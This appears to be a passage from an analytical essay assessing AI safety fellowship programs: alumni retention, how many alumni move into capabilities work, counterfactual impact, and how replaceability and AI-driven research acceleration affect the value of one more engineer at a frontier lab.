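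Clay used LinkedIn profiles, so his results depend on who lists a fellowship there rather than on who answers a survey. His sample includes 218 MATS fellows, about half of the 446 that MATS counts. He extracted the data with AI tools, then judged whether each person worked in AI safety himself. When a reader asked how he defined AI safety work, he said he had no definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the results as a rough indication.

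Two features of the dataset probably raise the 80 percent. The profiles include people who were still in a fellowship at the time, and a current fellow would naturally look like someone working in AI safety. Some alumni had also gone on to another fellowship instead of a job:

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 20.2% |
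| Pivotal | 67 | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people did more than one of the nine programs. Clay saw a second fellowship as a sign of inefficiency. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. Someone who moves from ERA to MATS is still in training, so counting them as retained in AI safety is weak evidence of where their career will lead.

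Two readers were surprised that the retention rate was so high. Clay pointed out that it matched MATS's own figure, but he agreed that it would be surprising if all nine programs kept people as well as MATS does. The match is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS and the figures were measured differently. MATS's 78 percent in 2024 included independent researchers, its later 80 percent included security and left out recent graduates, and Clay's 80 percent included current fellows.

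Another reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier AI companies and in which roles, the question that matters most for spillover. Clay answered that about 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, did, excluding those explicitly on safety teams. He offered to revisit the figure and gave no breakdown by company or role.

The 30 are not all capabilities researchers. Clay's definition covers anyone at a frontier company without a visible link to a safety team, so it would include a policy adviser or a recruiter. It could also include safety researchers. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic to work on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. The official job title was "Member of Technical Staff". If LinkedIn showed only that title, Clay could not have known that the job was in safety.

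### Evidence from other programs

Outside MATS and Clay's dataset, programs mostly publish success rates or lists of employers, which don't show how many alumni went into capabilities work.

BlueDot Impact advertises that 25 percent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. If that rate held for all of its more than 10,000 alumni, at least 2,500 of them would have found such roles. BlueDot's co-founder estimates that about that many people work full-time in the whole AI safety field. So either the rate applies only to some courses or years, or "impactful roles" covers much more than AI safety jobs. BlueDot also tells prospective students that hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, but it doesn't separate safety jobs from others.

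GovAI's three-month fellowship had a record 74 participants in 2025 (GovAI, 2026). GovAI lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. The list shows the range of destinations but not how many alumni went to each. A former fellow at Google DeepMind might be writing policy rather than training models.

ARENA judges its bootcamps by four criteria: finding strong participants, teaching them machine-learning skills, connecting them with people in AI safety and speeding up their move into the field. It would not mark a bootcamp down on any of these if a participant used the new skills on a capabilities team. The sixth bootcamp, in September and October 2025, had 27 participants, who rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10.

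Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles figures from elsewhere, reports that Anthropic hired more than 40 percent of participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program full-time. This figure needs confirmation from Anthropic. If it is right, the program sends a much larger share of its alumni to one frontier company than MATS sends to safety jobs at all for-profit companies combined. The figure does not separate safety team hires from other hires.

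SPAR and Astra do not seem to have published comparable figures. The missing data matter more for SPAR because it is larger. According to Kidd, it accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. SPAR's fellows work remotely and part-time, and many presumably return to the job or degree they already had, so it would be a mistake to apply MATS's percentages to them. Kidd suggested a study that would follow the alumni of several programs over time.

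### Why the capabilities figures differ

| Source and date | People covered | What counts as capabilities work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, early to mid-2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | Whatever respondents ticked as capabilities | 1.4% |
| Kidd's estimate, late 2025 | MATS alumni | Capabilities work at frontier companies | about 2% |
| Clay's dataset, apparently summer 2025 | 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | Any job at a frontier company outside an explicit safety team | about 4.5% |
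| Comment on Multiplier's essay, March 2026 | MATS alumni | Not defined | about 10%, if 80% are in safety |

All of these figures could be accurate at once, as an invented example of 100 alumni shows. Eighty do safety work. Two build models at frontier companies, and three have other jobs there, perhaps in product design or general software. Five do AI engineering at smaller companies, and ten have left AI.

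Kidd's definition would count only the two who build models. Clay's would count all five who work outside safety at frontier companies. Counting everyone who helps make or sell AI products would give ten, which produces the ratio of eight to one. If 46 of the 100 answered a survey, including only one of those ten, the share in capabilities would appear to be 2 percent.

The dates also matter, mainly for the 2024 survey, because its 21 independent researchers would eventually need another grant or a job. If five of them had since moved into capabilities, the share working on capabilities among the same 72 people would have risen from 1.4 to 8 percent. Job changes are a much less likely explanation for the gap between Kidd's 2 percent and the eight-to-one ratio, because those figures are only a few months apart. Unless one of them is wrong, the gap must come mostly from different definitions.

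The evidence suggests that roughly 2 to 5 percent of alumni do capabilities work at frontier companies. For capabilities work of every kind, 10 percent is the more cautious assumption. The earlier worked example, with 10 capabilities workers among 100 alumni, is therefore near the top of the published range. A calculation based on 2 percent would have to assume more harm per person, because it counts only the people who work on the most powerful models.

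The number could still be higher for a particular program or year. The published figures describe MATS best, which is among the most selective programs. The 80 percent figure excludes its recent graduates, who entered a job market in which frontier companies were larger and safety jobs were harder to get.

### Job changes and work inside companies

Every figure here describes alumni at one point in time. If someone spent two years on pretraining and then moved to a safety team, a later count includes them only as a safety researcher and misses their capabilities work. A move from safety to capabilities doesn't show up until the next count. Clay says his dataset could show what share of alumni are still in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship, but he has not yet published those figures.

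The figures also put each job in a single category, although two people on the same safety team may do very different things and one project can be both safety and capabilities work. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd argued that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Researchers developed it to steer models, but it also helped turn them into popular products, so someone who works on it could reasonably choose either category in a survey.

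Founders are even harder to classify. MATS reports that 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded active AI safety startups, but calling a company an AI safety startup assumes that it improves safety. A company can start with that aim and end up selling mainly to frontier model developers. In the discussion of his essay, Kidd named two companies with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, that sell material for training AI models. He compared them with about 150 organisations that promote safety. A critic in the same discussion expected many more such companies within a year or two, because the business had only recently become very profitable.

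MATS is trying to improve its data. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice from September, it said that its understanding of its impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will decide what to collect about fellows' careers and how often, and will combine public records with answers from fellows and mentors. Randomly chosen groups of informed evaluators will review the data. MATS wanted the analyst to start by 1 December 2026, so any figures from this work are probably some way off.

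## How much additional safety work the programs cause

The 80 percent of MATS alumni who work in AI safety or security might all be doing so even without MATS, and counts of where alumni work cannot rule this out. In the formula for a program's net effect, the unknown is p, the share of alumni in safety work who would not be there without the program. In the worked example, p was 30 percent.

### The multiplier argument

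Many supporters of field-building care less about the exact value of p, because they think trying to recruit a lifelong colleague is worthwhile even if it seldom works. In Multiplier's essay, Bergal names two premises behind this multiplier argument, one about how good the recruiter's own research would have been and one about how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Most of her evidence is for the second.

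Some simple algebra shows how much the argument demands. A researcher has T years of useful work left and spends c of them trying to recruit someone. The recruit starts contributing after d years and does r times as much work per year as the researcher. If *a* is the chance that the attempt adds a person who would not have come anyway, recruiting beats research when

> a × r × (T − d) > c

If 30 years are left, recruiting takes half a year, and an equally able recruit needs one year to become useful, *a* needs to be only 0.5/29, or about 2 percent. A recruiter who succeeded once in 20 attempts would still add much more research time than recruiting took. The required chance rises steeply as T falls, which matters to anyone who expects AI to take over this research within a few years.

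The algebra also leaves out replaceability. If someone equally good would have filled the post anyway, the field gains very little, even if the recruit would otherwise have become a banker.

### What people say influenced them

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey is the largest source on what people credit for their careers. The 329 respondents listed their top four influences without being given options, and 60 percent named at least one program or organisation that the foundation's field-building team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent. Twelve percent named the main conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence. Only six people named MATS, which was still small.

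Bergal gives several reasons for caution about the survey. The foundation found some respondents through field-building organisations. It also ran the survey itself, which may have primed people to think of programs it paid for. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

The survey also covered only people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Someone who attended a university group for a year and then went into finance would probably not have received it. The 60 percent therefore shows how often people who entered the field had been through a program, but it is only weak evidence of how often a program changes a participant's career.

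An influence can also be important without being necessary. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that knowing people in Oxford who thought about AI safety may have saved her about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but much later. A program is more likely to have changed the career of Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind. He expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships. He lists a call with 80,000 Hours among several influences. All three could truthfully name a program among their top four influences.

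MATS asked its alumni more directly what would have happened without the program. In its 2024 survey, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. MATS combined the two answers, which makes the figure less useful because "possibly" is a weak claim. Ten percent said the program had sped up publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. The most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, so these answers are weak evidence about whole careers.

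In the program's 2025 survey, alumni also described how MATS had helped them, with 32 mentioning better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills let a person do more or better work, but a résumé or a reference mainly helps one applicant beat another who might have done the job almost as well. Many alumni could therefore be right that MATS got them hired, even if it hardly changed the total amount of safety work. Employers still benefit because a fellowship saves them some of the cost of finding and testing candidates.

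Thirty percent of the alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, considers this possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report. She argues that people keen enough to do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people. But someone sure of a safety job would have little reason to work unpaid for ten weeks, so these alumni's willingness to do so may instead show how much they thought they needed the program.

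### Organisations that alumni founded

Founders provide the strongest individual stories. Marius Hobbhahn was unusually definite that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, which he said gave him time to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research group Timaeus, thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year.

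Even if Hobbhahn is right, MATS did not bring him into AI safety. He was already doing safety research in 2022 on a personal grant, which he also calls very important. He credits people in the Bay Area who encouraged him and the philanthropists who supplied Apollo's starting capital. If Apollo needed all of these, each supporter can correctly say that Apollo would not exist without them, and adding up their claims would count it several times. AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, lists two Apollo founders among its alumni.

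More than a tenth of the alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* did another fellowship after their first, so two programs can each report the same person as a success. A funder who divides each program's budget by its reported successes will therefore underestimate how much it costs to produce a new safety researcher.

### Estimates from career histories

Two programs have published figures that distinguish their effect on alumni's careers from what alumni went on to do. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares participants' jobs and plans in 2022 with their jobs in 2024. At the start, 18 of the 342 participants worked on AI safety, and two years later 123 did, more or less full-time. BlueDot estimated that 20 of them would not have been in the field without the course, and said it had helped the other 85 newcomers have an impact sooner.

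AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* from Arb Research, where Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin looked up 101 participants in three online camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. After excluding people with earlier experience in AI or related fields, the researchers were left with 8 whose direction the camp had plausibly changed.

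Arb also surveyed the camp's alumni. Four of 24 respondents, or 17 percent, called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of those who did not reply, the rate falls to 4 in 249, or 1.6 percent. Holton estimated that the camp was pivotal for 5 to 10 percent of participants and was 70 percent confident in that range. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, a conflict of interest disclosed in the assessment, but Holton had expected to find hardly any real changes of direction.

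| Program | Participants studied | Careers plausibly changed | Share of participants | Cost per changed career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 | 20 | 6% | about £7,500, at £440 per participant |
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 101 | 8 | 8% | $12,000–30,000; $6,000–60,000 at the extremes |

These costs don't include the participants' own time. They still look low compared with a year of grant-funded training for one researcher, which Arb calculates costs $53,000.

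The two studies also give rough values for p. At BlueDot, 20 of the 123 people in safety work (16 percent) would not otherwise have been there. At AI Safety Camp, it was 8 of 21 (38 percent). If p is 16 percent, the program in the worked example adds about 13 safety workers instead of 24. The benefit would then disappear if each capabilities hire did 2.6 times as much harm as each safety hire does good, down from 4.8 times before. If p is 38 percent, that threshold rises to about 6 times.

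Neither study had a comparison group. AI safety was growing quickly, and some of the camp's 8 researchers might have started publishing without the camp. The method also misses anyone who went into policy or operations and never published. Applying either figure to MATS is risky because MATS takes people at a later stage, when many have already committed to the field.

Programs also add safety work by helping people start sooner. If BlueDot helped its other 85 newcomers start six months earlier, it gained 42.5 years of work. The 20 workers it added would contribute 72 years if each had 3.6 working years before AI became as capable as people, as the University of Pennsylvania student assumed. More than a third of the added work would then come from people who were already heading into the field. Kidd, replying to Thomas-Walters, described speeding people up as MATS's main goal.

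Kairos (2026), which now runs SPAR and supports university groups, counted about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programs. It credits itself with a large but unspecified fraction of these moves, because many of the 80 had attended no other program and because it surveys participants before and after.

### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

A better estimate of p requires comparing participants with similar people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, checked what 17 programs had published. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results, one gave a full cost per outcome, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began.

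Programs can compare participants with the many applicants they reject. Pivotal, a research fellowship, accepts about 3 percent of those who apply. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their later careers is probably due to the program. Her main outcome is full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which an evaluator can usually find on LinkedIn without a survey.

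In an invented example, 40 percent of people just above the cutoff work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 25 percent of those just below it. The program caused only the 15-point difference, so for people near the cutoff, p is 15/40, or about 38 percent.

The method works only if scores near the cutoff barely predict who will succeed. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average". A half-point gap between two applicants therefore predicts very little about which of them will do better.

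Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Even with random assignment, reliably distinguishing 40 percent from 25 percent takes about 150 people in each group. MATS admits about 120 fellows per cohort, and few of them are borderline cases, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data across programs. In 2026 each mentor or team ranked its own applicants, so MATS could also compare the last person in each ranking to receive an offer with the first on the waiting list.

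Many people whom MATS rejects will do another fellowship, so comparing accepted and rejected applicants would measure MATS against the next-best program. A small difference might mean that the fellowships are interchangeable, but it would not show that the field could do without all of them.

A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, also objected that a cutoff study compares only the 15th applicant with the 16th, while the bootcamp exists mostly for its three best participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. When another commenter made a similar point about exceptional participants, Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has data to settle this. Either way, a cutoff study can help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it cannot show whether the program should exist.

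Random assignment would give the clearest answer. A program could admit its clear first choices as usual and choose by lottery among applicants it rates about equally. Kidd doubts that MATS should do this, because its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, a slightly weaker fellow wastes their scarce time, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now.

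Animal Advocacy Careers, which works in a neighbouring field, has assigned places by lottery. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports two trials, one with 134 applicants for a one-hour career call and one with 321 applicants for an online course. In each trial, the organisation invited a random half of the applicants. Six months later, those invited seemed to have made more career progress, though their attitudes had hardly changed. But more people in the control groups had stopped responding, so the remaining groups were no longer properly comparable. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant. LinkedIn profiles, which avoid the problem of missing answers, also pointed to a benefit, but over a period too short for most people to change jobs. The trials show that a career program can run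 a lottery, but they are only weak evidence that career advice works.

Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), which mostly concerns other causes, reports that applicants track their outcomes in very different ways and that the foundation may help set clearer standards for tracking them. ML4Good said that Thomas-Walters's audit had prompted it to publish its own impact assessment, and that it aimed to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

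### Diminishing returns to added researchers

A good estimate of p would show how many people a program adds, but the field may not need more of the kind of people the program trains. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially those outside the top 10 percent. They think the field has more good technical and policy ideas than people able to put them into practice. They argue that the shortage of generalists now limits the field more than the shortage of researchers does, though they don't claim that a generalist does more good than a researcher. They base this on two years of running programs and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

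They also say that research fellowships tend to steer people who are open to several careers into research. If so, a fellowship could turn a promising program manager into one more junior researcher, and she would appear in the statistics as a success.

MATS found a related problem when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Senior researchers are scarce, and each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. If an organisation can supervise five juniors and already has 30 good applicants, training ten more gives it a slightly better choice but doesn't let it hire more than five.

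This is a serious objection to the multiplier argument, which treats each recruit as an addition to the field. The objection applies least to alumni who found organisations, because they create jobs, and to those good enough to become supervisors. More funding will help only gradually, because senior researchers take years to train.

### Whether AI will outpace newcomers

Newcomers may not have those years. In March 2026, a commenter on Multiplier's essay predicted that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI at research. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028. They would already have put less effort into the early stages of the talent pipeline.

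Another commenter asked more generally whether people should favour direct work over field-building if powerful AI might arrive soon. The answer was that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of first getting involved, though the concern is somewhat valid for programs aimed at high-school students. Kairos has since reported that it now expects its most promising participants to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to estimate. The new estimate covers only perhaps the top tenth of SPAR's participants and the top 30 percent of those in its program for university organisers. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to enter the field.

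How long a recruit takes to become ready matters a great deal if the first commenter is right about 2028. A researcher who has two useful years left and spends half a year recruiting needs a 35 percent chance of success to make up for that time if the recruit is ready in seven months. If the recruit needs two years, the attempt can never make up for it. With 30 years left, the required chance was about 2 percent.

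One reply to the 2028 prediction was that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. On this view, they do more good by helping others understand what is at stake, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The commenter who made the prediction agreed that it applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who cannot help with research find it harder to attract mentors and collaborators, and someone who knows too little about the field could lose even the job of managing AI agents to another agent.

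The person who played down research also expected newcomers to keep up by using AI themselves. The MATS interviews give some reason to doubt this. Interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years, and judgment about which research is worth doing to become more valuable. This would hurt programs that mainly teach people to run experiments much more than those that train policy staff or founders.

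Kairos is nevertheless expanding its work with university groups, one of the earliest stages of the pipeline, as part of a two-year plan for which Coefficient Giving has granted it $50 million. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2028, the research side of that plan will succeed only if many of the students progress as fast as the select group on which Kairos based its estimate.

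## What a capabilities team gains from one more safety-trained engineer

A safety organisation with more good applicants than it can supervise gains little from one more, and a team that builds frontier models may be in the same position. If an alumna of a safety program joins such a team, the harm she does depends on whom the company would otherwise have hired and what that person does instead.

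Suppose a capabilities team has 100 posts and a safety-trained engineer gets the last one. The runner-up would have done 90 percent as much work as she does. The team would have filled the post either way, so it gains only the difference between the two candidates, which is a tenth of one engineer's work.

This replaceability argument was central to early effective altruism, and 80,000 Hours did much to spread it. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have taken the job. Some people went further and defended taking harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the harm if they refused.

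In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes treated a person's direct effect in a job as close to zero, and had used this as a partial defence of harmful work. It stressed that an employer may fail to fill the post, or may find the second-best candidate much worse than the best. Even if a replacement would have done half as much harm, the person who takes the job still adds the other half, which can be a lot. 80,000 Hours added that most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone even if another person was about to do so anyway. That point may matter to the alumna, but it does not change the net effect of the program that trained her.

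### Hiring everyone who is good enough

Kuhn had already objected in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms do not hire for a fixed number of posts. He said Jane Street, for example, was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. A new employee at such a firm takes nobody's place. If frontier companies hire this way, the team gains a whole engineer when the alumna joins, ten times the gain in the fixed-posts case.

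Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that a firm has to set its hiring bar somehow. As more people enter a sector, each extra hire becomes less valuable, and firms gradually raise the bar. A recruiter would still say that the firm hires everyone good enough, but the newcomer has made it slightly harder for others to get in. In the same discussion, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that one more person seeking a job in an ordinary labor market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

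### The elasticity formula

A number like Todd's comes from supply and demand. When pay falls by 1 percent, employers increase hiring by *d* percent (the elasticity of demand), and the number of willing workers shrinks by *s* percent (the elasticity of supply).

Now add one willing worker to a market that employs *L* people. Pay falls by a small fraction *x*. Employers want *d·x·L* more workers, while the number of people willing to work changes by 1 − *s·x·L*. Pay settles where the two are equal:

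> d·x·L = 1 − s·x·L, so x·L = 1 / (d + s)
>
> rise in employment = d·x·L = d / (d + s)

If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, employment rises by one third of a job per entrant, so if 300 people entered the market, employers would add 100 jobs and 200 other people would end up working elsewhere. If *d* is 3 and *s* is still 1, employers respond much more strongly to the fall in pay, and employment rises by three quarters of a job per entrant. *d* is zero in a market with a fixed number of posts and infinite in one where firms hire everyone good enough at the going rate.

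The displaced people who end up elsewhere may be less productive than the newcomer, and if so, the employers gain the difference. If the newcomer's work counts as 1, the total gain is 1 minus the work the displaced people would have done.

| Hiring | Rise in employment | Gain if displaced people are 90% as productive | Gain if they are 50% as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed posts | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
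| d = 0.5, s = 1 | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| d = 3, s = 1 | 3/4 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Everyone good enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Economists have few reliable estimates of either elasticity for a single industry. In a 2014 post, *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, 80,000 Hours therefore based its estimates on the type of job. It expected one more worker to add less than half a job in banking and consulting, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, between half a job and one in charities, whose workers strongly want to be there, and close to one in very specialised roles.

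Frontier engineers fit more than one of these descriptions. Banks and software firms can use their programming skills, but few people know how to train a very large model, and many of those who do care a lot about working on AI. 80,000 Hours thought that supply and demand described most junior jobs well, and that the idea of employers hiring everyone good enough became more plausible as people gained specialised skills. On that view, a new bootcamp graduate adds less than half an engineer at first, and more as she gains experience.

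### Where the displaced candidate goes

A company's own gain from a hire can be much smaller than the industry's. Suppose three frontier companies each have a fixed number of posts. The first hires an alumna instead of a candidate who is 90 percent as productive as she is. That candidate takes a job at the second company from someone 80 percent as productive as the alumna, who then takes a job at the third company from an engineer 70 percent as productive as the alumna. That engineer joins a bank. Each company gains a tenth of the alumna's output, while the industry gains three tenths. When the number of posts is fixed, the industry's gain is always the newcomer's productivity minus that of the person who leaves the industry.

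The effect also depends on where the last person goes to work. If he joins a bank, his work will have little effect on AI. If he joins a safety organisation, the alumna has indirectly added a worker to the safety field, though he may displace someone there in turn. If he joins a startup that sells training data to frontier companies, some of the harm remains.

The same reasoning must also apply to alumni in safety jobs, which weakens it as a defense of the programs. In the earlier example, a program added 24 people to safety and 5 to capabilities, which put the threshold for net harm at 4.8. Suppose a shortage of supervisors keeps the number of safety posts nearly fixed, so that each alumnus there adds only 0.4 of a worker, while each capabilities hire adds 0.78. The program then adds the equivalent of 9.6 safety workers and 3.9 capabilities workers, and the threshold falls to about 2.5.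 Replaceability helps the case for a program only if capabilities posts are easier to refill than safety posts.

### How frontier companies hire

Frontier companies do not seem to publish vacancy or acceptance rates for their research teams, so the evidence on replaceability is indirect. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that these companies had grown by a factor of two to three each year since 2022, but he gave no source. A critic in the discussion agreed that they can absorb a great many people.

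A fast-growing company doesn't have a permanently fixed number of posts, but each recruit may not add to its total staff. A company that plans to hire 2,000 people this year and has 5,000 good applicants will hire 2,000 with or without the alumna. She is a full addition to the staff only if the company would otherwise have left her post empty or if it created the post just for her.

Capabilities teams are unlikely to leave posts empty for lack of money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. High pay suggests that good candidates are scarce. Anthropic's residency pays the equivalent of up to $500,000 a year without requiring a background in machine learning, which would be odd if the company had many equally good candidates. But the residency is for senior people, so its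 pay is weak evidence of demand for recent bootcamp graduates.

Many more people apply for junior places than get them. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025 (about 7 percent of those who completed every stage). Many rejected applicants are presumably unsuitable, but early ratings of junior researchers predict later performance poorly, so some of them must be about as good as the people who got in. A typical junior alumnus is therefore fairly easy to replace.

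An exceptional researcher is much harder to replace. We lack direct measurements of how much researchers' output varies, but figures from OpenAI give a hint. In October 2026 the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Spending is an imperfect measure of output, and some of the heaviest users may be wasteful. Still, if output varies even half as much as spending, the runner-up for a senior post could easily be far less productive than the person who got it.

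When a capabilities team hires a typical alumnus, it seems reasonable to count the gain as a third to three quarters of an added engineer, and a cautious evaluator would use three quarters. For an exceptional researcher, the figure is probably close to one.

### Limits on computing power

An engineer also needs computing power to test her ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress depends on both inputs:

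> progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company with 1,000 equally productive researchers hires one more, its research labor rises by 0.1 percent. With the same computing power, progress speeds up by only 0.055 percent, because the new researcher's experiments take processors away from her colleagues'. If the company also buys enough processors to keep each researcher's share constant, progress speeds up by 0.1 percent.

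With computing power held fixed, Greenblatt's exponent cuts the five-day speed-up in the earlier worked example to less than three days.

However, companies may not hold computing power fixed. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. Hiring a good engineer creates the same incentive on a tiny scale. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one Anthropic researcher described being limited by ideas and computing power and no longer by code. If that is typical, a company gains little from an engineer who mainly turns other people's ideas into code, and much more from one who knows which experiments are worth running.

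### AI that does the engineer's work

Code has probably stopped being the main constraint because AI now writes so much of it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace.

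If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Better software is only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Labor is only about half of what goes into better software, so the increase in labor must be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times.
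3. The easiest discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, which raises the required increase to perhaps tenfold.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring more people, however many, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person. If she is right, the few engineers who come from safety programs matter very little compared with the company's own AI.

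Other estimates of the effect on researchers are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and inferred that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. If agents multiplied it by ten, researchers should have been willing to give up 90 percent of the team. The two companies may differ, and people are bad at answering hypothetical questions about losing their colleagues, but the gap shows how uncertain Cotra's figure is.

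METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A newly trained engineer might do this kind of task on a capabilities team. The newer model sped up the work by a factor of 1.8, almost as much as adding an equally good colleague would if the two could divide the task perfectly.

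AI's effect on the value of one more engineer depends on whether it makes her more productive or does the research on its own. Suppose 1,000 researchers with AI do as much work as 10,000 without it. If AI makes each person ten times as productive, a new engineer adds the work of 10 researchers without AI, which speeds up research by 0.1 percent. If AI agents instead do the work of 9,000 researchers on their own, she adds only the work of one, which speeds up research by 0.01 percent.

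Agents currently seem to do both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) compares their performance across research tasks, and EconoTimes reports the main results. Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the increase may be because researchers handed over different tasks. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An engineer who can write that code well is therefore still hard to replace with an agent, unlike one who watches training runs.

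People also still make the most important decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that staff set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change soon.

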